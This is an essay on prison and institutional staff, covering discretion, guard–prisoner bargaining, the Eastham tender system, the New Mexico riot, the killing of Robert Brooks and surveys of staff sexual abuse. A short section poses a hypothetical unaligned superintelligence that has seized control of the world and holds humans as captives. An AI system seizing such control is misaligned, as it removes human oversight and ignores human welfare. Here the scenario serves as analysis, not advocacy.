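# Prison and institution staff as a source of both abuse and mercy, and what would remain under AI custodians

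## Custodial staff and the power they hold

Custodial staff are the guards, nurses and care workers who run daily life in prisons, psychiatric hospitals, care homes, immigration detention centres and camps. The people who live there cannot leave, or cannot leave easily, and depend on staff for food, bedding, medicine and safety. Some staff beat, neglect or exploit them, and some pity them, break rules for them and strike bargains with them. One person may do several of these things in a single shift.

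Most decisions staff make are small. One prisoner told researchers that he had no pillow when he first came in. He went up to two officers who were chatting and waited until one asked what he wanted, told him he wasn't entitled to a pillow, and went back to the conversation. "It can turn you into a different person," the prisoner said. In *What is Philosophy in Prison?*, the criminologist Alison Liebling (2021) sets his account beside that of another man. An officer fetched this man a cup of water at lock-up so that he could make tea, and he took it as a sign that someone wanted to recognise him as a person. Drawing on Liebling's work, her colleague Ben Crewe (2026) writes in *Conceptualising the Use of Authority in Prisons* that handing over a pillow can have "existential significance".

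Two men's recollections about a pillow would be weak evidence on their own, but Liebling has also surveyed the moral climate of many prisons. She reports that suicides are more likely in dehumanising prisons, and that indifferent or unfair treatment can lead to more anger, alienation and violence. Prisons with worse treatment may differ in other ways too, so the surveys do not isolate the effect of the officers. Still, an effect is to be expected because prisoners depend on officers for so much. As the philosopher Lisa Rivera points out in *Coercion and Captivity* (2014), a prisoner generally eats, sleeps, washes and exercises only as the people holding him allow. If he needs a pillow, he has to ask an officer because he cannot go out and buy one. In some poorer countries families bring the food, but he can keep and eat it only if the prison lets him.

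### Total institutions

The sociologist Erving Goffman called places of this kind "total institutions" in *Asylums* (1961). In a total institution, many people in the same position live and work together, cut off from wider society for a considerable time, under a formal administration that organises their whole daily life. Most people in modern societies sleep, work and amuse themselves in different places, with different companions and under different authorities. Inmates do all of this in one place under one authority. They do each activity with a large group of others, and staff treat everyone in the group alike. Officials set the timetable, and the activities form a single plan that is supposed to serve the institution's official aims.

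Goffman sorted his examples into five groups. The first is homes for the blind, the old, the orphaned and the poor, whose residents society regards as incapable and harmless. The second is mental hospitals and tuberculosis sanatoria, which hold people whom others consider both incapable and an unintended danger. The third is jails, prisoner-of-war camps and concentration camps, which exist to protect a community from what it takes to be deliberate danger, and where the inmates' welfare is not the immediate concern. The fourth includes barracks, ships, boarding schools and work camps, and the fifth includes monasteries and convents. Goffman's list does not include immigration detention, which has locks and uniformed custody officers like a jail but holds people while a state decides whether they may stay or arranges to remove them.

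No real place matches the description exactly. Jones and Fowles (1984), in *Total institutions*, read it as an ideal type, a deliberately pure model to compare with actual hospitals and prisons. They argue that a completely closed institution would die off, because every institution takes in staff, supplies, visitors and inspectors from outside and sends people and stories back out. Goffman's groups also overlap in practice. *Residential care institutions for people with disabilities in Russia* describes homes where people with schizophrenia, dementia, epilepsy and cerebral palsy live together, all admitted because they could not fully look after themselves.

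Prisons and care homes confine people for different purposes. Rivera would not call a woman with dementia a captive if her carers restrict her movements for her own safety, because captivity in Rivera's sense serves the captor. Imprisonment is meant to serve the society outside. Inmates also differ in how they can resist bad treatment. A wing of prisoners can refuse to return to its cells, but a resident with advanced dementia has nothing comparable to withhold. Yet both are similarly dependent on staff. Jones and Fowles mention, among Goffman's examples of indignity, inmates who must beg humbly for a glass of water, and a care-home resident who cannot reach the jug is in the same position. It is therefore useful to call anyone in confinement a "captive", in a looser sense than Rivera's, and whoever holds day-to-day power over that person a "custodian".

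Goffman also described a split between a large managed group and a small supervisory staff. The staff often work an eight-hour day and then go home to ordinary lives, while the inmates stay. Each group tends to see the other through narrow, hostile stereotypes, and staff may even use a special tone of voice when talking to inmates. Goffman was mainly interested in the inmates' world, so research on prison officers is a better starting point for learning what custodians do all day.

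### What a prison officer does all day

The work is mostly dull. *The Caretakers of Punishment*, David Scott's account of English prison officers from the mid-2000s, lists an officer's tasks on a residential wing: unlocking cells, checking locks and bars, counting prisoners, serving meals, handing out toilet rolls, changing laundry and delivering post. Officers also play pool, read the newspaper and drink tea. Mornings and mealtimes are frantic, and occasionally there is a cell fire or a fight. Weekends are the slowest because there is no work or education. Many officers wanted a secure job, and surveys have found little evidence that they joined to help offenders.

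Scott divides custodial work into four functions, adapted from an earlier American study by Lucien Lombardo. The first, security, means preventing escapes through head counts and searches of cells and bodies. Supervision means making sure prisoners are in the right place at the right time doing the right thing, escorting them to work, education or visits, watching them and picking up information. Service covers food, laundry and requests, and, on its more human side, noticing that someone is becoming self-destructive and trying to help. Policing means keeping order. Officers break up fights, look out for bullying, drug dealing and gambling, write reports on rule-breakers and take part in disciplinary hearings.

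One officer does all this to the same people, often within the same hour. He may search a man's cell in the morning, serve him lunch and notice in the evening that he has stopped talking. Under England's old separate system, the authorities restricted what warders could say to prisoners and forbade any personal relationship. They permitted talking in 1922, and Scott notes that officers largely resented the reforms that followed. Much of what officers can now do to help or harm prisoners depends on this personal contact.

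### Why the job leaves discretion

Discretion is a custodian's practical freedom to decide whether and how to apply a rule. Scott argues that the English Prison Rules leave officers a great deal of it, because they are so comprehensive that an officer could find a justification in them for almost any action, and enforcing them fully would be highly oppressive and impractical. Officers are also responsible for keeping the wing calm, which can conflict with enforcing the rules. An officer who reports every man who dawdles on the way back to his cell will spend the evening writing and face angry prisoners in the morning. Much of the service work has no useful rule at all, since no regulation can settle how long to stand at a door listening to someone who is upset.

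For *Picking battles*, Haggerty and Bucerius (2021) interviewed 131 correctional officers in four prisons in western Canada about such choices. Before applying a rule, the officers considered how prisoners, fellow officers and supervisors would interpret the decision. This discretion makes leniency hard to measure, because official figures on rule-breaking reflect what officers decided to write down. A wing with few recorded offences may be well behaved, or its officers may let things go. Most of the evidence on discretion therefore comes from interviews and from researchers' observations on prison landings, though officers may describe themselves too favourably.

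Researchers broadly agree that prison officers exercise discretion, but they disagree about its purpose. Liebling and Price (2003), in *Prison Officers and the Use of Discretion*, treat the flexible application of rules as a key feature of the work. In their view, officers usually hold more power than they use, and by under-using it they keep the peace through talk and relationships. Scott thinks this sort of peacekeeping is rare. He sees officers using discretion to secure deference and get through the day, in ways that no court or public body can inspect, and he points out that someone who chooses which rules to apply also chooses to whom. Both accounts can be true at once, since an officer who overlooks a breach may be keeping the peace while also reminding the prisoner that the officer could have enforced the rule. But Scott's point about scrutiny applies even to kind decisions, because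 the next prisoner has no right to the same treatment.

A prison is not always better when its officers use their power less. Crewe, Liebling and two colleagues compared seven prisons in England and Wales, five of them privately run, about fifteen years ago. Prisoners generally found the private-sector officers nicer. But in the four prisons at the core of the comparison, prisoners in the public ones rated most aspects of their relations with staff higher, including fairness and respect. The private-sector officers were often inexperienced. They could not answer questions or settle complaints, they were strict and lax about the wrong things, and on some wings prisoners took over the authority that staff had failed to use.

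Crewe explains the pattern with two scales. The heavy–light scale describes how oppressive the staff's authority feels, and the absent–present scale describes how visible, competent and engaged with prisoners as people the staff are. By his account, prisoners generally prefer a heavy prison with staff present to a light one where they are absent, although the extremes of both are bad. He regards prisons that are heavy and absent as especially illegitimate, such as the American-style supermax, which controls prisoners tightly and gives them almost no meaningful human contact. The scales sort what researchers saw and heard, and placing a prison on them is a matter of judgement.

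### Mercy, rule-bending, corruption and neglect

If leniency can be good or bad for the person who receives it, it helps to distinguish between several things that look alike from a distance.

Mercy is treating someone in one's power less harshly than one is allowed to, or than others expect, for that person's sake. For example, a prisoner swears at an officer, who could report him but lets it pass because the prisoner learned that morning that his mother had died. The officer has broken no rule if reporting was optional.

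Rule-bending means breaking a rule, or not enforcing it, in a captive's favour, whatever the motive. An officer who ignores a forbidden card game to avoid an argument is bending the rules, because the players benefit even though he acted for his own sake.

Corruption is the misuse of a custodial post for private gain, as when an officer smuggles in a mobile phone for £500. The British government's practice note *How to counter bribery and corruption* similarly defines it as "the abuse of entrusted power for private benefit". The sociologist Gresham Sykes's broader phrase "corruption of authority" covers how guards gradually lose their formal authority through friendship and favours, with or without money.

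Neglect is a failure to give captives the care or protection they need. It can happen without any wish to harm, as when a care worker alone on a night shift leaves a bedridden man in one position until morning. But some neglect is deliberate, and Scott lists it among the informal sanctions officers can use to make prisoners obey.

A single act can fall under several of these headings. Suppose an officer shares his lunch with a prisoner. Some English prisons forbid this, and there he has bent a rule whatever his motive. If he did it because he felt sorry for the prisoner, who had missed his own meal while at court, it is also mercy. If the prisoner's brother is paying for the lunches, it is corruption. If the man in the next cell also missed his meal and gets nothing because the officer likes him less, the officer is neglecting that man. An observer would see the same act each time, and would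 need to know the rule, the motive, what the officer gets out of it and who goes without to tell the cases apart.

Official definitions do not always make these distinctions. The Home Office's *Management of counter corruption in immigration removal centres and pre-departure accommodation* states that corrupt acts may bring emotional, sexual or work-related gain as well as financial gain. It also accepts that corrupt staff may act from "noble causes", breaking rules for reasons they believe are right. Corruption is gross misconduct, and staff can lose their jobs for it. On a strict reading, an officer who gives a detainee extra food out of pity could face the same charge as a smuggler. The Home Office's *Counter Corruption Framework* asks staff to develop supportive relationships with detained people while consciously maintaining professional boundaries. Doing both is hard, so a figure for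 "corruption" in detention may include some acts of mercy.

### The case of an AI custodian

In all these institutions, humans carry out the custody, even where the real captor is something larger. A convict, as Rivera says, is a captive of the state, but guards and wardens hold him. Suppose instead that an artificial superintelligence, an AI system far better than humans at practically every intellectual task, has taken control of the world. It is unaligned, meaning that it pursues goals that do not include human welfare as humans understand it. People are nevertheless alive, and the system provides for them and controls their movements, supplies and safety without any human staff. Suppose too that it shares no norms with them, so a captive cannot appeal to a common standard of conduct, as a prisoner can still appeal to an officer's sense of what is decent. No such system exists, and whether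 one would keep humans alive at all is disputed. The question is which of the cruelties and kindnesses of human staff would disappear along with the staff, and whether it makes sense to suppose a custodian with no norms in common with its captives.

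## Why guards bargain with the people they guard

Prison officers are sometimes lenient because they need things from prisoners that they cannot easily get by force, so they offer small favours in return. The standard account of this exchange is Gresham Sykes's *The Society of Captives* (1958), based on his research in the 1950s at the New Jersey State Prison in Trenton. About 300 guards, clerks and professional staff were in charge of about 1,200 men serving anything from a year to life. Sykes studied a maximum-security prison because it was the closest thing in American life to a totalitarian system. Its officials had walls, guns and a rule for nearly everything, but prisoners still broke the rules and guards often let them.

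### The limits of total power

People usually obey a manager or a police officer partly because they think they ought to. Sykes found that the New Jersey prisoners recognised the guards' authority but felt no moral duty to obey. An order alone therefore achieved little, and a guard needed another way to get prisoners to follow it.

Force is the obvious way to make prisoners obey, but a guard on a cellblock is one man among hundreds, and if he keeps calling for help he becomes a problem for managers who are already short of staff. Force is also a poor way to get work done, because several guards can carry a man out of his cell but can't physically make him work a shift in the laundry. Scott, drawing on research by Kelsey Kauffman, adds that coercion controls only the person officers use it on, that they have to keep escalating it, and that it leaves the original dispute unsettled. Prisoners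 may also take revenge.

Guards could punish men officially by stopping their recreation, putting them in solitary confinement or taking away "good time", the days that good behaviour takes off a sentence. These penalties added less than one might expect, because the men had already lost their liberty and most of their possessions, and society allowed officials to take only a little more. Officials had even fewer rewards to offer, since the prison gave each man his mail, visits and recreation when he arrived, and they could then only threaten to withdraw them.

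A guard also needed the prisoners' help, because his superiors judged him by his cellblock. Sykes had explained this in an earlier article, translated into Spanish as *La corrupción de la autoridad y la rehabilitación* (1956). A noisy, dirty block could keep a guard from getting a pay rise or a promotion. One of the best things he could offer the men in exchange for keeping the block calm was to ignore minor offences, or to avoid places where he might discover them. Sociologists call this kind of unwritten settlement a negotiated order.

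Guards also wanted prisoners' goodwill in case of a riot. Prisoners might take a guard hostage, and his life could then depend on how he had treated them. Sykes noticed that guards rarely spoke of this fear, but their wives spoke of it more openly.

He did not think the rules were pointless. An unpaid gambling debt can end in a stabbing, and a prisoner can trade stolen food for a weapon. Most small offences lead to neither, but the guard has to decide on the spot which ones to take seriously, while the prisoners watch.

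### Friendship, reciprocity and default

Sykes thought bribes seldom had much to do with the corruption of authority. (A later section covers smuggling and bribery, which have their own causes.) He described three subtler influences.

One reason was friendship. A guard spends his whole shift close to the prisoners, with no office to retreat to and no subordinate to deliver unpopular orders for him. If he acts aloof, they ridicule him. He may resent his superiors' reprimands and baffling instructions, and the prisoners sympathize because they also feel at the mercy of arbitrary power. He also doesn't always see them as criminals. Sykes mentions the bookmaker, the man convicted of deserting his wife, and the man who protests his innocence loudly and convincingly. A badly paid guard may even enjoy knowing a famous swindler.

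Reciprocity meant that guards overlooked offences in exchange for quiet. Decades later, David Campbell and Jarrod Shanahan saw the same exchange in New York City's jails on Rikers Island, where both served short sentences for protest activity. In *Locked Together*, they describe a dormitory where men smoked all day against the rules. The smokers blew the smoke out of the windows, covered the smell with homemade air fresheners and avoided smoking too much at once. The officers must have smelled the smoke, but they tolerated the smoking as long as nobody made it too obvious.

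Sykes used "default" to mean that guards let prisoners take over their work. A lazy, indifferent or naive guard may gradually let trusted prisoners lock doors, write reports or check cells during the count. Officers at Rikers sometimes had no choice. The lighting controls in one unit were so confusing that officers unfamiliar with them often had to ask a prisoner into the control booth to turn off the lights. When prisoners there held a large strike, officers ended up pushing the mops and food carts themselves.

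Authority lost in these ways is hard to recover. A new guard on a lax block has to withstand jeers from prisoners who see the existing arrangement as their right. A guard who has been lax is in a worse position, because a prisoner can threaten to send his superiors an anonymous note about everything he has let pass.

### How common the exchange is

Sykes admitted that he did not know how far the corruption of authority went, since guards have good reason to hide it. Lucien Lombardo, who surveyed officers at Auburn prison in New York State, challenged Sykes's finding in the 1980s. Glaser and Fry (1987), in *Corruption of Prison Staff in Inmate Discipline*, replied that Lombardo's statistics were the wrong kind for measuring such corruption. They combined quantitative and qualitative research in three California prisons and reported support for Sykes's analysis, including the roles of reciprocity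 and default. They also cited Hewitt, Poole and Regoli's survey of a federal prison at Fort Worth as confirming it.

How researchers ask officers about bargaining may affect the answer. Campbell and Shanahan cite a 1998 study of six long-term prisons in the north-eastern United States. Officers choosing from a list of answers were unlikely to say that they managed prisoners through reciprocity, but when they answered open questions they typically described doing so. A low figure from a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that officers don't make bargains, especially as many of them would call the practice common sense and would not recognise Sykes's name for it. This doesn't settle who was right about Auburn.

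Calling these arrangements "corruption" is also partly a judgement. Sykes wanted to know whether prison reforms people, and he feared that the arrangements taught prisoners to collude and deceive, and made them less responsive to legitimate authority. Someone who thinks the rules are excessive, or that a guard's main job is to keep people safe, could think that a guard who overlooks the same card game is doing his job well.

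### Peacekeeping or submission

Liebling and Price regard officers' under-use of power as peacekeeping. In their account, staff and prisoners need each other, and daily life depends on agreement between them. Prisoners serve the food, work in the library and act as orderlies, and everyone wants to get through the day. Liebling and Price most emphasize what they call personal authority, which prisoners accept because they regard the officer's wishes as legitimate.

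Scott doubts that this acceptance is usually voluntary. He argues that officers expect slightly more respect from prisoners than they give in return. Drawing on Goffman, he describes how staff may test new arrivals for obedience and, if one resists, turn the test into a contest to break his will. A prisoner who has lost several such contests expects to lose the next and stops resisting. His wing may then be calm even though he has agreed to nothing. Scott accepts that some officers try to respect prisoners' rights, and that a discretionary decision can be better than one that strictly follows the rules. But he objects that prisoners' lives come to depend on their personal relations with officers, which leaves the prison largely without law.

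Officers at Rikers tolerated some smoking, and for a while both they and the smokers got what they wanted. Then one group of heavy smokers became careless, and ignored an officer who asked them, almost apologetically, to cut down. Soon afterwards a captain ordered them to stop, disliked their answer and walked out. Within minutes an armoured search team had arrived and dumped the group's bedding and belongings in a heap. The team also confiscated one man's boots, the only shoes he had. The other prisoners blamed the smokers for breaking the pact and made them clear up. Although the officer's first request looks like peacekeeping, the officers had decided how much smoking was too much. The man who lost his boots could hardly complain that they had tolerated it all week.

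Another episode fits Scott's view better. A prisoner's expensive new trainers disappeared after a search, and he filed repeated grievances. Another prisoner, who was on good terms with the officers, then passed on a warning from the security captain that if the complaints didn't stop, there would be another search and everyone would lose their shoes. Staff used their informal understanding with prisoners to stop a man using the formal procedure meant to protect him. Campbell and Shanahan describe only the places where they were held, and they are openly hostile to the jail. Still, their account shows that informal dealing can produce intimidation as well as tolerance.

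### Dependence and the terms of the bargain

Whether a prisoner can bargain or has to submit depends on what each side can do to the other. The sociologist Richard Emerson stated the general principle in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B depends on A more when B strongly wants something A controls, and less when B can get it elsewhere.

A prisoner can get toilet paper, an unlocked door and an accurate report of what happened only from an officer, which gives the officer great power over him. But the officer depends on the prisoner for a quiet shift, so the prisoner has some power in return. A prisoner who can calm or stir up forty others has much more to offer than one who keeps to himself. Officers at Rikers relied on the most powerful men in a dormitory to keep the others in line, an arrangement known there as "running the dorm".

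A small example shows how the terms might work out. It is an illustration, and the numbers come from no real prison. Suppose that a guard and a prisoner can either keep the peace or fight. A fight would cost the guard *c* in injuries, paperwork and trouble with his superiors, and it would cost the prisoner *d*. The guard can offer concessions worth *t* to the prisoner, and for simplicity they cost the guard the same amount. Compared with a fight, peace then leaves the guard better off by *c* − *t* and the prisoner better off by *d* + *t*. If they split the gains equally, *c* − *t* = *d* + *t*, and so

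*t* = (*c* − *d*)/2.

With *c* = 10 and *d* = 2, the prisoner gets concessions worth 4, and each man is 6 better off than if they had fought. If a fight would hurt them equally, *t* is zero. They still have reason to keep the peace, but neither makes concessions. If *c* = 2 and *d* = 10, *t* is −4, and the prisoner makes concessions, perhaps by doing extra work or dropping a complaint.

The equal split is an assumption, and nobody can measure one man's bruises against another man's paperwork. In practice a concession, such as ignoring a cigarette, is often worth much more to the prisoner than the guard loses by making it, which leaves more room for a deal. An unattractive feature of bargaining is that it rewards the ability to cause trouble, and people who are frail, frightened or close to release have little of that ability. Suppose another prisoner is hoping for parole, so he would lose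 8 from a fight. With *c* still at 10, he gets concessions worth only 1. The man with little left to lose gets four times as much, although he may need it less and have behaved worse.

### Texas after *Ruiz v. Estelle*

If prisoners and staff keep a prison calm through informal deals, ending them should have visible effects. The Eastham Unit in Texas is the best-documented case. In 1981 it held nearly 3,000 men, all of whom had been in prison at least three times. James Marquart worked there as a guard for 19 months, and he and Ben Crouch returned in late 1984 to observe and to interview 30 officers and 60 prisoners.

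*Judicial Reform and Prisoner Control* (Marquart and Crouch, 1985) describes a prison where order depended on nearly 150 prisoners known as building tenders. They ran the living areas, where guards had no regular posts. They counted the other prisoners, reported weapons, settled quarrels and protected guards from attack. With the staff's tacit approval, they also beat men who broke the rules, and guards routinely used force too. In return, the tenders got open cells, better-laundered uniforms, separate times for bathing and recreation, and clubs or knives. The guards made this bargain with only a few prisoners, and the others suffered for it. Fourteen of the 18 head tenders were white, in a prison where 36 per cent of the men were white.

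In December 1980 a federal judge, William Justice, ruled in *Ruiz v. Estelle* that conditions in Texas prisons were unconstitutional. The state resisted at first, but in May 1982 it agreed to abolish the tender system by the start of 1983. The department also began to punish guards for beating prisoners, and it dismissed one at Eastham in March 1983. Eastham nearly doubled its guard force and for the first time posted guards inside the living areas. Marquart and Crouch then counted the offences for which prisoners went to solitary confinement:

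| Offences punished with solitary confinement | 1981 | 1982 | 1983 | 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking an officer | 4 | 21 | 38 | 129 |
| Threatening an officer | 4 | 5 | 38 | 109 |
| Weapons offences and homicides among prisoners | 86 | 82 | 145 | 225 |
| All offences | 487 | 404 | 889 | 1,182 |
| *Average number of prisoners* | *2,938* | *3,224* | *3,150* | *2,607* |

Most prisoners had made the concessions under the old order, but now the guards made more of them. They had to explain rules, negotiate over them or ignore breaches. Many let verbal abuse pass, and their supervisors overlooked petty offences to avoid clogging the disciplinary hearings. One guard said that he didn't care what the prisoners did as long as they left him alone. The illustration above would predict a change in this direction, because a guard could now lose his job for beating a prisoner, which raised *c*,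 and prisoners had less to fear from a confrontation, which lowered *d*.

The rise in recorded violence is harder to explain. Marquart and Crouch think the tenders' removal left a vacuum. The tenders had usually investigated disputes and decided them, though they sometimes let the men have a supervised fist fight. Their informers had also made it hard to keep a knife. Afterwards men armed themselves because they expected others to be armed, and some joined gangs. Crowding does not explain the rise well, since the number of prisoners fell by more than 300 between 1981 and 1984. The guards' inexperience may explain part of it, because by late 1984 half of those working inside had been in the job for less than a year. There were also more guards who could be attacked and who could write reports.

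The 1981 figures also leave out much of the violence that the court had objected to, because guards and tenders often beat a man instead of reporting him before the reforms. The table therefore cannot show whether an ordinary prisoner was more likely to be hurt in 1984 than in 1981. Homicides are harder to hide, and they rose from none in 1981 to three in 1984, but those are small numbers from one prison. Marquart and Crouch nevertheless judge that the cell blocks had become clearly more dangerous, at least in the first few years after the ruling. They also report that ordinary prisoners were glad to be rid of the tenders.

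### The New Mexico riot of 1980

A worse breakdown had already happened at the Penitentiary of New Mexico, near Santa Fe. Early on 2 February 1980, prisoners overpowered several guards in a dormitory. They went through a corridor gate that staff had left open, smashed the newly fitted glass of the control centre and took the keys. The riot lasted about 36 hours. Thirty-three prisoners died, most of them killed by other prisoners, and about 200 were injured. The rioters took 12 guards hostage. They beat and raped some of the hostages, while other prisoners protected guards, and all 12 survived. The guards Sykes described had stored up goodwill among prisoners to protect themselves in a riot like this.

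In *The 1980 New Mexico Prison Riot* (1982), the sociologist Mark Colvin traces the riot to a change in how staff kept control. In the early 1970s the prison had offered education, jobs and contact with the outside world, and staff had tolerated a good deal of drug dealing. Influential prisoners had something to lose from disorder, so they helped prevent it. After 1975 new managers cut back the programmes and suppressed the informal arrangements. Staff came to rely more on punishment and on pressing prisoners to inform on one another. Prisoners stopped trusting each other, and the most violent gained influence. Many of the dead were suspected informers whom rioters hunted down in the protective custody unit, which fits this account.

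Bert Useem, another sociologist, puts more weight on a general breakdown in the prison. Living conditions had worsened, management was in disarray, and the prisoners were too divided to act together even during the riot. The prison was also overcrowded, and the rioters might never have got beyond a few dormitories if the gate had been locked and the glass had been stronger. These explanations are compatible. The loss of incentives could explain why prisoners stopped helping to keep order, and poor security could explain how a fight in one dormitory spread through the whole building. Managers withdrew the incentives in the same years that conditions got worse, so it is impossible to tell from one riot how much each contributed.

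Both cases suggest that officials who quickly remove an informal arrangement without a working replacement may endanger prisoners as well as staff. Neither case proves that the old order was good for prisoners. Most men at Eastham had lived in fear of the tenders, and tolerating drug dealing in New Mexico probably suited the dealers best.

### Captives with little to offer

In all these prisons the staff needed something from the people they held. The Nazi concentration camps come closest to a system without that need. In *The Order of Terror* (1993), the German sociologist Wolfgang Sofsky argues that the power of the SS, the organisation that ran the camps, differed in kind from ordinary domination. A tyrant wants obedience and generally spares those who obey, but camp guards could beat or kill a prisoner who had done exactly as he was told. On Sofsky's account, even labour served largely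 to exhaust and humiliate prisoners, and the SS could replace those who died.

In Emerson's terms, the prisoners depended almost completely on the guards, who depended hardly at all on any one prisoner. In the bargaining example, *c* would be near zero and *d* very high, so the prisoner should make large concessions to avoid violence. But most prisoners owned nothing a guard wanted that he could not simply take. Some guards also gained from cruelty, because they enjoyed it or because it raised their standing among their colleagues, and a prisoner would have had to compensate them for giving it up.

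Even there the keepers needed some cooperation. Sofsky writes at length about the prisoners whom the SS put in charge of barracks and work gangs. They received food, better quarters and power over others, and they enabled a small staff to control a huge population. The SS needed people in these posts but could replace any individual, so the holders were never safe. In 1943, when Germany was desperate for labour, the SS introduced bonus vouchers for prisoners who worked hard. The vouchers were worth little to starving people, and the killing went on, but the timing suggests that the SS was more willing to offer rewards when it had more use for the prisoners' work.

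### What bargaining requires of a custodian

A custodian has reason to bargain only if he wants something that his captives can give or withhold, such as quiet, labour, information or his own safety. Making concessions must also be less trouble for him than getting it by force or from someone else. He needs discretion, since a guard who had to apply every rule would have nothing to offer. Both sides also need some reason to think the other will keep its word, and they are more likely to have one if they must deal with each other again the next day.

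A guard who bargains with prisoners does not need to like them, feel sorry for them or believe that they deserve fair treatment. A thoroughly selfish guard could run a tolerant wing, but would have reason to stop once he found an easier way of keeping it quiet. Real guards are seldom so consistently selfish. Campbell's supervisor in the Rikers kitchen let him take extra food, and kept paying him after he had quietly stopped coming to work. The supervisor once asked him to inform on other prisoners, and the favours continued after Campbell refused. The favours gave Campbell a reason not to cause trouble, so self-interest may explain part of this, but Campbell and Shanahan also mention that the supervisor sympathised with him over his criminal case.

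## How guards come to use violence and sexual abuse

A guard who bargains with prisoners holds back from force because it makes his shift easier. Some violence is also practical, as at Eastham, where beatings helped a small staff control nearly 3,000 men. But guards also beat people who are already in handcuffs and have nothing to give them, and they risk prison by doing it. The killing of Robert Brooks in New York State is unusually well documented because body cameras that the guards thought were off recorded the beating.

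### The killing of Robert Brooks

Brooks was 43 and serving a 12-year sentence for assaulting a former girlfriend. On 9 December 2024, after an altercation with other prisoners at Mohawk Correctional Facility, staff transferred him to Marcy Correctional Facility, near Utica. Guards there began beating him in the infirmary soon after he arrived.

Silent camera footage shows Robert Brooks on an examination table with his hands cuffed behind him as guards punch and kick him, hit him in the chest with a shoe, and lift him by the neck and drop him. Jo Ellen Knott reports in *Differing Judicial Outcomes for the New York Guards Who Killed Robert Brooks* that the assault lasted 16 minutes. Brooks died in hospital the next day from compression of the neck and repeated blows. According to Courthouse News, staff filed false reports about the force they had used.

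Some guards took part by watching. Michael Fisher stood near the doorway for seven minutes, and his lawyer argued that he had come in after the beating began and could not have known how badly Brooks was hurt. David Walters admitted that he stood by and kept a nurse from intervening (WSYR, *Former Prison Officer David Walters Remains Free on Bail*, 2025).

A grand jury indicted ten guards in February 2025, and three more agreed to plead guilty to reduced charges and cooperate with prosecutors. The outcomes for the ten come mainly from JURIST's *New York corrections officers charged in death of inmate* (2025), Marco Poggio's *Officer Guilty Of Murder, 2 Cleared In NY Inmate Beating Death* (2025) and the Associated Press' *Prison guard accused of failing to step in during fatal inmate beating* (2026):

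| Guard | Most serious charge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| David Kingsley | Murder | Jury convicted him of murder and manslaughter; 25 years to life |
| Matthew Galliher, Nicholas Kieffer | Murder | Jury acquitted both |
| Nicholas Anzalone, Anthony Farina | Murder | Pleaded guilty to first-degree manslaughter; 22 years each |
| Christopher Walrath | Murder | Pleaded guilty to first-degree manslaughter |
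| Michael Mashaw | Manslaughter | Pleaded guilty to second-degree manslaughter; up to 9 years |
| David Walters | Manslaughter | Pleaded guilty to second-degree manslaughter; 2⅓ to 7 years; free on bail during his appeal |
| Michael Fisher | Manslaughter | Jury deadlocked; pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment; six months agreed, deferred during his appeal |
| Nicholas Gentile | Tampering with evidence | Pleaded guilty to a lesser offence than manslaughter |

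Fisher was the last to be tried, in January 2026. His appeal and Walters's both concern whether a guard commits a crime by failing to stop his colleagues. Before Walters pleaded guilty, the judge had said that state law gave corrections officers a duty to intervene. A month later, as Devin Brazell explains in *The Case Against the Marcy Correctional Officers*, the same judge told the jury in the murder trial that the duty came from a departmental directive and that breaking it was not enough to convict. Walters now wants to withdraw his plea. A court was due to hear his appeal in October 2026, according to WSYR's *New Development In David Walters Case* (2026). In September 2026 the state agreed to pay $24 million to settle the family's lawsuit, according to Jimmy Vielkind's *Family of man beaten to death by NY prison guards* (2026).

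### Sexual abuse by staff

Several people saw guards beat Brooks, but sexual abuse more often happens out of sight, and a prisoner may be afraid to report it to the abuser's colleagues. Confidential surveys of prisoners are therefore more useful than official complaints. The largest in the United States is the National Inmate Survey, which Field, Lauger and Kottke-Weaver (2025) report in *Sexual Victimization in Prisons Reported by Inmates, 2023–24* for the Bureau of Justice Statistics. Most prisoners answered alone on a touchscreen, listening to the questions through headphones.

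A total of 27,541 adults in 177 prisons completed the questionnaire. After the statisticians weighted the answers to match the whole prison population, 2.2% had reported sexual contact with staff in the past year, or since they arrived if that was more recent. Nationally this would be about 26,600 people. The figure was 2.9% in 2007 and 2.4% in 2011–12, and only the fall since 2007 is statistically significant. Men and women reported almost equal rates. The survey counts all sexual contact with staff, even if the prisoner was willing, because prisoners cannot legally consent to it. (A later section takes up relationships that look consensual.)

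Rates varied greatly between prisons. At Bedford Hills, a women's prison in New York, the estimate was 13.5%, about six times the national rate. Only 108 women there completed the questionnaire, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 8.0% to 21.8%, but even its lower end is far above the national rate. In seven of the 177 prisons, no participant reported sexual victimisation by staff or other prisoners.

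The figures are allegations that nobody could investigate, because the survey was anonymous. Field and colleagues do not know whether false reports outnumber unreported incidents. Only 55.8% of eligible prisoners took part. If none of the others had sexual contact with staff, the overall rate would be roughly 1.2%. If they had it at twice the rate of those who answered, the overall rate would be about 3.2%. Tennessee also refused to allow the survey in its prisons, and eight California prisons did not take part.

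An officer has many ways to pressure a woman he wants to abuse. He can allow or refuse a phone call, search her cell, or write a report that delays her release, and she will have to see him again the next day. Filing a complaint may give her little protection. In December 2022, a jury convicted Ray Garcia, the former warden of the federal women's prison at Dublin, California, of sexually abusing women in his custody, and courts also convicted several of his staff. Prosecutors said Garcia had told one woman there was no point in reporting him because he was friends with the person who investigated staff.

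### Fear and revenge

Much of the recent evidence on why guards become violent comes from the review that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered after Brooks's death. Investigators from the law firm WilmerHale visited prisons, conducted hundreds of interviews and published a 277-page report in July 2026. Soon after they began, guards at Mid-State, a prison across the road from Marcy, beat 22-year-old Messiah Nantwi to death. The investigators studied a prison system that already had a serious problem, so their findings may not apply elsewhere.

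Officers have reason to be afraid, because they are outnumbered and some of the people they guard are dangerous. Both officers and prisoners told the investigators that violence was frequent. A frightened officer may use force before he knows whether he needs it. New York's officers used pepper spray 124 times in one year a decade ago and 4,758 times in 2024, as WXXI News reported in *Report catalogs rise in New York state prison problems* (2026). Officers blame a 2021 law that limited solitary confinement, which they say contributed to rising violence. Prisoners surveyed for the review overwhelmingly thought the force was unjustified. The increase alone doesn't show who is right, because officers may also have started using spray where they once used their hands or batons.

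Revenge is easier to recognise because it comes after the danger has passed. In September 1971, prisoners at Attica, also in New York, seized the prison and took officers hostage. Four days later, state police and guards retook it with gunfire that killed 29 prisoners and 10 hostages. Officials announced that prisoners had cut the hostages' throats, but autopsies soon showed that this was false. Meanwhile, guards and police made naked prisoners who had already surrendered run between lines of men who beat them with batons.

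Fear does not explain why guards kept beating Brooks for so long while he was handcuffed. They also had little time to develop a grudge, because he had just arrived.

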